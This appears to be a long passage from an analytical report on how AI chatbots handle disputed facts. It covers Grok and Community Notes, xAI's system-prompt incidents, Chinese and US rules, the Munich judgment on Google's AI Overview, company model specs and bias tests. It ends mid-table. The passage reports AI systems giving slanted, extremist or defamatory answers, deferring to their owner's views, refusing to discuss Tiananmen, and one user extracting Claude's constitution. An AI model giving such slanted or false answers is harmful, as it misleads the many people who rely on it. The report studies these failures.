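The fall of a quarter also isn't enough to calculate the elasticity, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the return on working a problem out. If the return fell by 5%, the elasticity is about 5.6, which is above the critical value, but if the return halved, the elasticity is only about 0.4.

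A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia on subjects where ChatGPT is an effective substitute for it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the study, which two of them co-wrote. Comparing subjects within one site helps to rule out causes that affect the whole site, such as a change in its editing rules. The comparison is less reliable if the subjects that ChatGPT handles best were already losing readers for other reasons. A lasting decline in Wikipedia would affect many people besides its own readers, because AI systems and Grokipedia also depend on it.

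### Community Notes before and after Grok

Community Notes allows a more direct test, because its volunteers and Grok answer questions about the same posts on the same platform. On March 7, 2025, Grok began replying to X users who tagged it. In a working paper described in the Indicator article *@Grok Is This True?*, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before this launch to project participation in Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection by a statistically significant amount.

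The estimate depends on the projection being accurate, and anything else that changed in March 2025 would count as Grok's effect. The projection is based on a trend from only three months, which included Trump's inauguration and the Los Angeles wildfires. Those events may have given volunteers unusually many posts to check. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suspected that people were using AI systems as a substitute, but they said they couldn't conclude from their data that Grok had caused it.

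Participation had stopped growing before Grok arrived. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote notes for most of the scheme's first two years. The number passed 20,000 by the end of 2023 and levelled off at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024. The most active 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, so if some of them had grown tired, the totals could have dropped even without Grok.

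There is less evidence that participation was already falling. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports possible "signs of fatigue" among the volunteers, and its later article on Grok describes a "gentle decline". Both appeared after Grok's launch, so Grok may have caused part of the decline they describe.

*Asking Grok*, published in May 2026, concludes that Grok complements Community Notes rather than replacing it. The researchers studied 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about between March 7 and May 28, 2025. The number of prompts to Grok about a post made no significant difference to whether people requested a note on it or whether it got a helpful one, after the researchers allowed for other differences, including the post's topic, its likes and replies, and its author's followers.

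They also found that Grok typically replied within three minutes of a prompt, while the volunteers' first helpful note on a post typically came 21 hours after the post itself. Of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, 85.7% had a prompt to Grok first. Grok's answer may therefore be the only one available for most of a day.

### Why the findings on Grok can differ

The two studies seem to disagree, but they make different comparisons. Zhou and Hou compare the whole scheme before and after the launch, while *Asking Grok* compares posts with each other after it. Timing doesn't explain the apparent disagreement, because the studies cover almost the same months.

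Suppose Grok's arrival made volunteers lose interest everywhere, so that the share of posts getting a note fell from 10% to 8%, whether users prompted Grok about a post once or fifty times. A before-and-after comparison would show this drop of a fifth, but a comparison between posts would miss it because the drop was the same for all of them. *Asking Grok* warns that its data can't establish whether Grok affects how likely notes are or how soon they appear.

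Even for individual posts, finding no link between prompts to Grok and notes doesn't rule out an effect. Suspicious-looking posts attract both, which would make the two rise together. If Grok's answers also discouraged some people from writing notes, these tendencies could cancel out. Adjusting for likes and replies only partly corrects for this, because a post can be popular without looking suspicious.

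The word "complement" adds to the confusion. *Asking Grok* uses it to mean roughly that Grok answers quickly and the volunteers answer later with more scrutiny, but two services can work at different speeds and still compete for the same people's time. Economists usually mean that more of one thing raises demand for the other, and the study found no sign of that.

In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 84.4% of the posts that users asked Grok about had no volunteer-written note of any kind. Grok may be covering posts the volunteers would never have reached, or people who might have written notes may have asked Grok instead. Of the posts that did have notes, 45.5% got their first note before anyone asked Grok about them, so Grok's answers can't have prompted or prevented those first notes.

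Community Notes from later years will be harder to use as evidence, because AI accounts have been writing them since September 2025. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* gives an idea of the scale. The number of notes could hold steady or rise while fewer people write them.

X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so Grok can't have displaced a visible note on the many posts it judged true. Volunteers had nevertheless written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

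## Who can change the verdicts: owners, governments and courts

Somebody who wanted to slant the corrections on Community Notes would have to win over many volunteers who usually disagree with each other, or change X's rules for the scheme. An employee with access to Grok's system prompt only has to add a sentence to slant its verdicts for everyone, even if Grok has no aims of its own. Governments and courts change verdicts more slowly, but they can reach many companies at once.

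### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed showed an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone. He said the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

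The instruction removed the evidence for one answer, though it didn't specify what Grok should answer. If a search had found eight reports that named Musk as the worst offender and two that named somebody else, Grok would have had only the two to work with. It could have summarised them faithfully and still misled the user.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to an xAI statement that Neowin (2025) reproduces. xAI said in the statement, which IT-Online also quotes, that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that for several hours Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and that users noticed. xAI corrected the bot but didn't name the person responsible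 or publish the altered wording.

Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to close that gap, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reported that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and that xAI didn't at first make clear whether the same change was responsible.

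By July, Grok's prompts were public, so anyone could read the July 6 instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Another new instruction was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in replies to users and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread screenshots, and xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

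Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said an update to software outside the language model had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. One instruction was for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so extremist posts could draw extremist replies. xAI said it had removed the old code.

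That same week, users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when asked for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so in the system prompt. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what the company or Musk thought. Musk's views could therefore influence Grok's answers even though apparently nobody had told it to consult them. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead.

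Most of what the public knows about the causes of these incidents comes from xAI, which has reason to prefer explanations that involve one employee or some old code. These are also only the cases that users could see. Users noticed when the bot brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, but they would probably have missed the effect of an instruction to trust one newspaper slightly less.

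### China's tests before release

In China, the government sets conditions that a chatbot has to meet before the public can use it. The draft rules of April 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect that August and requires only that providers take effective measures to make their content more accurate and reliable. It kept the political requirements that content uphold "core socialist values" and not, among other things, incite people to subvert state power or undermine national unity.

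The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 gives the assessment numbers:

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers |
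| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The developer can run the tests itself or hire someone else to, but officials decide whether to accept the result.

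A high score shows that a model's answers are acceptable under the rules, not that they are true. For example, an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could count against a model. Because every competitor faces the same test, a user who compares several Chinese chatbots may find that they all avoid the same subject.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government set its own standards for language models in July 2025, but only for models that federal agencies buy. Trump's executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires these models to be developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for facts, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under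 "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

These principles can conflict, because the order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Whether employers reply less often to applicants with certain names is a factual question that researchers can test by sending matched applications. A model might report their findings accurately, mention unconscious bias as a possible explanation, and still look ideological to an official applying the second principle. The order's complaint about an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers is easier to defend, since their race isn't in dispute.

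Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, to let companies meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. One could therefore argue that xAI met the requirement by publishing its instruction about media bias, although the instruction might still fail the rest of the neutrality test or the truth-seeking test.

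OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance that followed in December, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Each agency decides whether a model complies, mostly from what the vendor tells it. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the results of tests that use paired questions on political topics, and details of what a company changed to comply with a foreign government's rules. The guidance doesn't require companies to tell the public what they changed to satisfy the US government.

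Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A contracting officer who reads a company's own test results can't easily tell which questions the company left out. However, the order does provide for charging the vendor the cost of removing a non-compliant model if the agency cancels the contract.

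The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, then struggled to turn these principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft repeated the neutrality test, and a June version banned contractors from introducing ideological bias through training data, system prompts or the sources a model searches. The final clause, issued on September 28 and effective October 19, replaces these terms with "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

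The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In interviews for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what this phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause gave officials less opportunity to use it politically, but still left some room to pressure a vendor.

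A company that dislikes these terms can sell to other customers, so the order gives the government far less control than China's rules do. But when Trump signed it, he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). If a company finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two, a change it makes for federal agencies could also reach its other customers.

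### The Munich judgment

Courts usually intervene after a person or business complains. On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, Google's summary above the results, began "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had mixed up the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

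The publishers' lawyer emailed Google a complaint on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred him to an online form, which he used. A search eight days later produced a similar summary, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising industry, gives this timeline in its account of the judgment.

On May 28, Munich Regional Court I issued a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. For years, German courts had made search engines responsible for other people's pages only after somebody reported an obvious violation. Google argued that the same protection should cover its summaries. The judges disagreed and treated the summary as Google's own statement, for three main reasons:

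- The summary presented its findings in its own words and under its own headings, with advice on what to do.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have discovered this by comparing the summary with its sources, without investigating the publishers at all.
- If Google weren't responsible, the victims would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

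Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the summary was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check it. It added that a summary would be much less useful than Google claimed if readers had to check every statement in it. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that Overviews now end with a small grey warning about mistakes, but doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would change the outcome.

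The judges classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. But they gave it less weight because an algorithm had generated it and it expressed nobody's conviction. It also rested on a false connection to other companies. The lack of conviction therefore didn't excuse Google, and it weakened the company's claim to free expression. The decision comes close to answering philosophers who worry that nobody takes responsibility for a machine's assertions, at least when an assertion harms someone who can sue.

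The ruling is provisional, and Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München* reported that it wasn't final. Google had a month to appeal, but TCI Law writes that it isn't known whether the company did. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview, but it dismissed the case because the Overview in question wasn't false.

Nobody could bring this kind of case over most disputed facts, such as the date of a war or how a vaccine works, however many people believed a chatbot's error. Liability also gives operators a reason to remove true warnings along with false ones. If 95 of every 100 warnings that an AI system gives about companies are true, an operator that removes them all avoids five possible lawsuits, while users lose 95 good warnings and have no claim against the operator. TCI Law raises the same problem with a user who asks whether a suspicious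 email is a scam and gets no answer because the operator fears being sued.

For most of the damaging factual claims, the burden of proof was on Google, so a company may also have to withdraw a true statement that it can't prove. The court did leave room for criticism by refusing to prohibit a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions unethically, because neither summary had made that claim, even if readers might infer it.

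### A public standard for truthfulness

The most developed proposal for a general standard is *Truthful AI* (2021), written before ChatGPT's release by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. It argues that societies should hold AI systems to a stricter standard of truth than people. Laws for people mostly target lies, such as fraud and perjury, and proving a lie means showing what somebody believed. Whether AI systems believe anything is disputed, so the paper proposes prohibiting "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

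On this standard, a system's mistake is excusable if the evidence available at the time supported it. Grok's claim to be "100 per cent sure" that the Netanyahu video was a deepfake would probably fail, because Grok had no good evidence for such certainty. The Munich summary would fail more clearly, since checking it against its first source would have exposed the error. The standard also rises as systems improve, so a mistake that was excusable in an early chatbot may be negligent in a later one.

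Evans and colleagues propose institutions to judge AI systems before and after release. A certifier could test a new model on questions with known answers, and another body could rule on individual statements that people complained about. The second body would work somewhat like the Munich court, except that people could complain even if their own reputation hadn't suffered.

They warn that political interests could capture these certification bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda. Capturing a certifier would do more damage than capturing a newspaper, because companies would train their systems to pass its tests. If the certifier's answer key were wrong on five questions out of a hundred, every certified system would learn the same five errors. Users could compare ten certified chatbots and get the same wrong answers from all of them, so a market that looked competitive would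 behave like an epistemic monopoly on those five questions.

Defenders of public standards can reply that somebody already sets standards for these systems. Without a public body, xAI decides how far Grok should trust the media, and it need not give reasons or hear objections. A regulator could be required to publish its rulings, and a court could overturn them. This is a good argument for oversight, but it doesn't justify letting an official body decide every disputed fact. If xAI gives Grok a bad instruction, people can still compare its answers with those of other companies' systems, but a bad official answer may affect every system.

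The danger depends heavily on what the body tests. It could check that a summary's sources contain the claims it attributes to them, as the Munich court did, without taking a position on any wider controversy. It could also check that a system doesn't demand stronger evidence against one party's politicians than against another's. These tests would have caught the Munich error and might have caught Grok's February instruction. They wouldn't catch an error that every source shares, because the body would need an official answer to the disputed question to do that. When experts and governments disagree on a question, the risk of capture seems to me to outweigh the likely gain.

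### Whether publishing the prompts would be enough

Disclosure avoids the problem of official truth because it lets outsiders see a company's instructions without giving anyone power over the answers. It worked well in February 2025, when users read the instruction protecting Musk and Trump and objected, and xAI removed it. In May, xAI hadn't yet begun publishing its prompts, so outsiders could only guess at the wording behind the replies about South Africa.

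The July failures show the limits of publishing the system prompt. Anyone could read the changes of July 6, but this didn't prevent the posts two days later. People who looked for the cause in the published prompt pointed to the line about political incorrectness, while xAI eventually blamed old instructions that other software had added. Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. A slant can also come from the training data or from the people who grade a model's answers, and readers can't see either in a system prompt. They also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

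Testing a system's answers can reveal a slant whatever its cause, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a system used to accept 60% of a certain kind of claim and now accepts 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a tester who drew fresh questions each time would need nearly 400 questions before the change and as many after it. If the change affected only one subject in fifty, a general test of 1,000 questions would include about 20 on that subject, far too few to detect a change of that size.

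This is easier when the prompt is published, because testers can see which answers a change is likely to affect. After reading the July 6 instruction, a tester could have written several hundred questions on which newspapers and X users disagreed, and compared Grok's answers before and after the change. But she would have needed access to the earlier version, which only xAI could provide once it had replaced it.

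## How a system should answer a question people dispute

Even a company that does not want to slant its chatbot has to decide what counts as a good answer to a disputed question. The origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, is a hard test because the question has a true answer that nobody has proved.

Many virologists think the virus that causes Covid-19 passed to people from infected animals, probably at the Huanan market in Wuhan. Others think it escaped during research, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Many of the earliest known patients lived near the market, and swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the institute studied related bat viruses. In June 2025 a group of experts advising the World Health Organization concluded that the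 available evidence suggested the virus came from animals. The group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China hadn't supplied the records it had asked for. In January 2025 the CIA had judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

### Four answers about one virus

A chatbot could give a flat verdict:

> SARS-CoV-2 came from infected animals at a market in Wuhan.

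It could survey the positions:

> Some scientists believe the virus came from animals. Others believe it escaped from a laboratory. There is no consensus.

It could give a probability with the evidence behind it:

> An animal origin is more likely, at roughly 75%. Early cases clustered around a market that sold live animals. The main reasons for doubt are that nobody has found an infected animal there and that a nearby laboratory studied related viruses. A laboratory record of a close match would change this estimate sharply.

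Or it could supply sources and leave the judgement to the user:

> Here are the WHO group's report, a summary of the US intelligence assessments, two studies of the market and a critique of them.

A flat verdict is quick to read and avoids false balance, which makes a lopsided dispute look even. But it leaves out the doubt, and a reader who accepts it can't answer the first objection she meets. It also gives everyone who asks the same answer, so if it is wrong, they are all misinformed in the same way.

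A survey of opposing views can leave a false impression even when every sentence in it is true. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those readers thought the experts agreed less, and were worse at telling lopsided issues from evenly divided ones, even though they had the full count in front of them.

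How much this matters depends on how lopsided the evidence is. In a survey of 168 specialists that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, the average estimate for a natural origin of COVID-19 was 77%. According to press reports in March 2025, Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%. The table gives the average squared-gap score (lower is better) that three readers would get if each estimate were right.

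| What the reader ends up believing | If a natural origin is 77% likely | If a laboratory origin is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly natural | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| A toss-up | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 77% natural | 0.18 | 0.48 |

If the specialists are right, a reader who concludes from the survey of positions that the question is a toss-up does slightly worse than one who accepts the flat verdict. If the German service is right, treating the question as a toss-up is by far the safest belief. So the better a system can tell which experts to trust, the less sense it makes to give the survey.

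A probability is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, and a figure such as 75% can look more precise than it is. If the system also gives its evidence, a reader can reject one item and revise the estimate. The evidence also makes the answer easier to prove wrong. Marchal and colleagues include this quality, falsifiability, among the properties they think a trustworthy AI system needs.

Supplying only sources leaves the most reasoning to users, but only if they read the sources, and many chatbot users don't. The system also influences what users conclude by choosing which sources to show. One critique for every two studies might suit the market evidence, but the same ratio would mislead someone asking whether vaccines cause autism.

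### What OpenAI tells its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the context without taking a side, though it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

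The question of the virus's origin is factual, so these rules favour stating which origin has better support. But where there are several perspectives, the document requires the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", and acceptance can differ from evidence. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a laboratory, while the specialists in the survey leaned heavily against that view. The rule would be clearer if it specified whose acceptance counts.

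OpenAI also tells the model to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. So by default, ChatGPT should call an animal origin "likely" rather than "75% likely". This sounds more natural, but one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it stops hedging. Suppose the first four outcomes score 2, 1, 0 and −1 points. If a confident wrong answer loses 2 points, the model should answer confidently when it is more than 50% sure and give no answer when it is less sure, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer loses 6 points, the model should hedge when it is between 50%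 and about 83% sure. A model that was 77% sure COVID-19 had an animal origin would therefore state it flatly under the 2-point penalty and hedge under the 6-point penalty. OpenAI asks for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm, which amounts to raising the penalty for confident errors.

Refusing to answer isn't neutral under these rules. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda". Its example of a bad reply is telling a user who asks about Tiananmen Square that the subject is beyond the model's current scope. DeepSeek often answers in much the same way. Under these rules, the facts in an answer also shouldn't change because the user has revealed her opinion.

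Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override much of this. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the product may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, and pledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) not to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

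### What Anthropic and xAI tell theirs

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and uses it to train Claude, so its influence doesn't depend on a system prompt. *Claude’s new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company published the document on January 21, 2026, after a user named Richard Weiss had got Claude to reproduce a version of it.

Under the constitution, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This matters for the virus because official bodies disagree about it. The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. On contested political topics such as abortion, though, Anthropic wants Claude to discuss the arguments and, by default, keep any opinion to itself, as many professionals do.

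Claude talks to a very large number of people at once, so nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, encourage independent thinking and avoid making everyone's views alike. Claude can still say that some claims are false.

The constitution also suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and treating the reply as a policy for all of them. It applies this mainly to requests that might be dangerous, but the exercise is also useful for disputed facts. Of 1,000 people asking where the virus came from, some want a quick answer, some are writing essays and some want to win an argument. A flat verdict serves only the first group well, and if it is wrong, it misleads all 1,000. A reply that states which origin is more likely, then gives the main evidence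 and a link or two, would serve most of them.

xAI's published instructions are much shorter and say more about whom Grok should distrust. The prompt it released in May 2025 for the Grok bot on X told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The July 2025 version, besides its instructions on media bias and political incorrectness, told Grok to look for sources representing all parties.

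All three companies want their models to state unpopular conclusions when the evidence supports them, but they differ more on where a model should start. OpenAI's rules start from "reliable sources", Anthropic's from the evidence, whoever disputes it, and xAI's from suspicion of established sources. On the virus, that suspicion doesn't obviously favour either side, because the WHO's advisers and the CIA are both mainstream authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic also set out when a model should withhold an opinion on moral and political questions. Those early Grok prompts gave much less guidance on this.

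### When the question has several meanings

"Did the virus come from a lab?" could mean at least three things. Scientists might have engineered the virus, a natural virus might have escaped from a laboratory that stored it, or a researcher might have caught it while collecting samples from bats. Good evidence against engineering is only weak evidence against the other two. A chatbot that assumes the question is about engineering and answers "no" without stating that assumption may be right about engineering but still mislead the person who asked.

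*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a closely related problem. Ambiguity collapse happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the argument through which people would normally work out what the term should mean. The concept also covers vague terms, such as "tall", which have one meaning but no sharp boundary.

A clear example comes from an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots about the word's ordinary meaning. One reply was an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, while other prompts produced the opposite answer. Everyone agreed on what was in the garden, but landscaping could mean making land look better, maintaining plants or altering the ground in any way. A judge would usually compare these meanings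 and give public reasons for choosing one, whereas the chatbot's yes presented that choice as a fact about English.

People also pick one meaning and ignore the rest, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models make this worse in three ways. A model repeats the same habit across an enormous number of questions, users tend to treat a polished reply as final, and there is usually no identifiable author and no way to appeal. They add that agreement between models wouldn't solve the problem, because it could make a contestable reading look like the only one.

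They propose remedies at several stages:

- Developers could train models to notice when a question has several readings, and reward them for listing the readings or asking which one the user means.
- Companies could show different readings side by side, with a control for switching between a best guess and the alternatives.
- Platforms that use a model to apply a policy could run each case against several paraphrases of that policy. If the verdicts differ, a person would review the case and perhaps rewrite the policy.

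The last proposal is attractive because it uses a model's inconsistency to find the hard cases. But it would miss any case where the model gave every paraphrase the same questionable reading. The paper is also conceptual, so it doesn't show how often ambiguity collapse occurs or how much harm it does. Its writers accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. Someone who asks whether the virus came from a lab probably doesn't want a long discussion of the wording, but one extra sentence would be enough to distinguish the claim that the virus was engineered from the claim that it escaped by accident.

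### Testing for political slant

OpenAI published a test of its models' political bias in October 2025. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

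It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. But most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could still show bias.

The grading scheme is also ambiguous. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it listed faults for the grader to look for, such as personal political opinions, lopsided coverage and dismissal of the user's viewpoint. But it relied on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which mean different things in different political traditions. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the grading model's interpretation of those terms.

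Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
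| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's own model did the grading but ranked two competitors highest, which makes simple favouritism less likely. Newer models have since replaced all six.

A high score doesn't mean that a model's verdicts are accurate. A model that wrote equally good essays for an animal origin and a laboratory origin would do well on this kind of test, whichever was true. Giving both sides equal support is reasonable when a user asks for an essay, but it would be a serious fault when a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism.

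Independent researchers have more often found that models lean left. In a 2024 study, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the chatbots scored left of centre. Such results need careful interpretation, because Paul Röttger and colleagues showed the same year that models gave different answers when forced to pick from a list than when they could answer freely, as they would with a real user.

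In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem by having about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant. This is better evidence of how readers perceive answers, but readers can't always tell slant from accuracy. If the facts on a question favour one party, an accurate answer may look biased to supporters of the other.

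### Whether holding back misleads

A company worried about looking partisan can simply have its model describe both sides of every question. The main objection is that this misleads people about settled matters. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism and gets a paragraph for each side may reasonably conclude that scientists are divided. OpenAI accepts the objection and tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

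Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and may decide too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, after President Biden had ordered a new intelligence review and several scientists had called for a proper investigation of both possible origins. The loose term "man-made" could also have widened the ban, because a hurried moderator or a program could easily have applied it to the separate claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory.

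This is a strong argument against deleting posts, but a weaker one against stating a conclusion. Facebook's rule removed one side's claim from the discussion, whereas a chatbot can state a conclusion and explain what evidence would overturn it. The argument's strength also depends on the question. Researchers in several countries have compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link with autism, so an answer that withholds the conclusion leaves out the most useful finding. There is no comparable body of evidence on the origin of the virus, and the records that might settle it are missing.

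Some apparent disputes about facts are also disputes about values, and there a model can be firm about the facts and reticent about the values. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about the first version of the document, proposes that a model separate the factual claims from the value judgements and explain what follows if the user holds a particular value, instead of presenting "both sides". If asked whether governments should ban risky virus research because of Covid-19, the model could say that the laboratory origin is unproven, describe accidents that have certainly happened elsewhere, and explain that the answer depends on how much risk the user would accept for better vaccines.

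If a chatbot had said in February 2021 that most specialists favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, and had given their reasons and the gaps in the evidence, it would have had little to retract in May.

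## Sharing the decision between AI systems and people

A company can write careful instructions for its chatbot and still be the only one deciding what the chatbot tells people. Some designs instead have AI systems gather evidence, write drafts or argue, while people decide what to accept. The largest in use is Community Notes, where AI systems have been writing corrections since September 2025 but only people may rate the corrections.

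### How Community Notes scores a note

To take part, people must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept to the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They propose notes on posts they find misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply display the notes with the most votes, because a large enough faction could then publish whatever suited it. Its algorithm looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree, and it does this by predicting each rating as a sum:

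predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the same for everyone, and leniency is how generously a person rates notes in general. The algorithm finds the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, so people who rate alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers. It isn't given anyone's politics, but in practice negative viewpoint numbers go with left-leaning rating habits and positive ones with right-leaning habits.

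When rater and note are on the same side, the last term is positive, and the algorithm attributes part of a good rating to their shared viewpoint. It uses only the note's helpfulness to decide whether to display it. Suppose the baseline and leniency total 0.3 for each of two raters, whose viewpoints are +1 and −1. If both rate a note 1, its helpfulness plus its viewpoint and its helpfulness minus its viewpoint must both equal 0.7, so its helpfulness is 0.7 and its viewpoint is 0. If the second rater gives it 0 instead, the difference must be −0.3, so its helpfulness is 0.2 and its viewpoint is 0.5.

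| Rater at +1 | Rater at −1 | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Displayed at a threshold of 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
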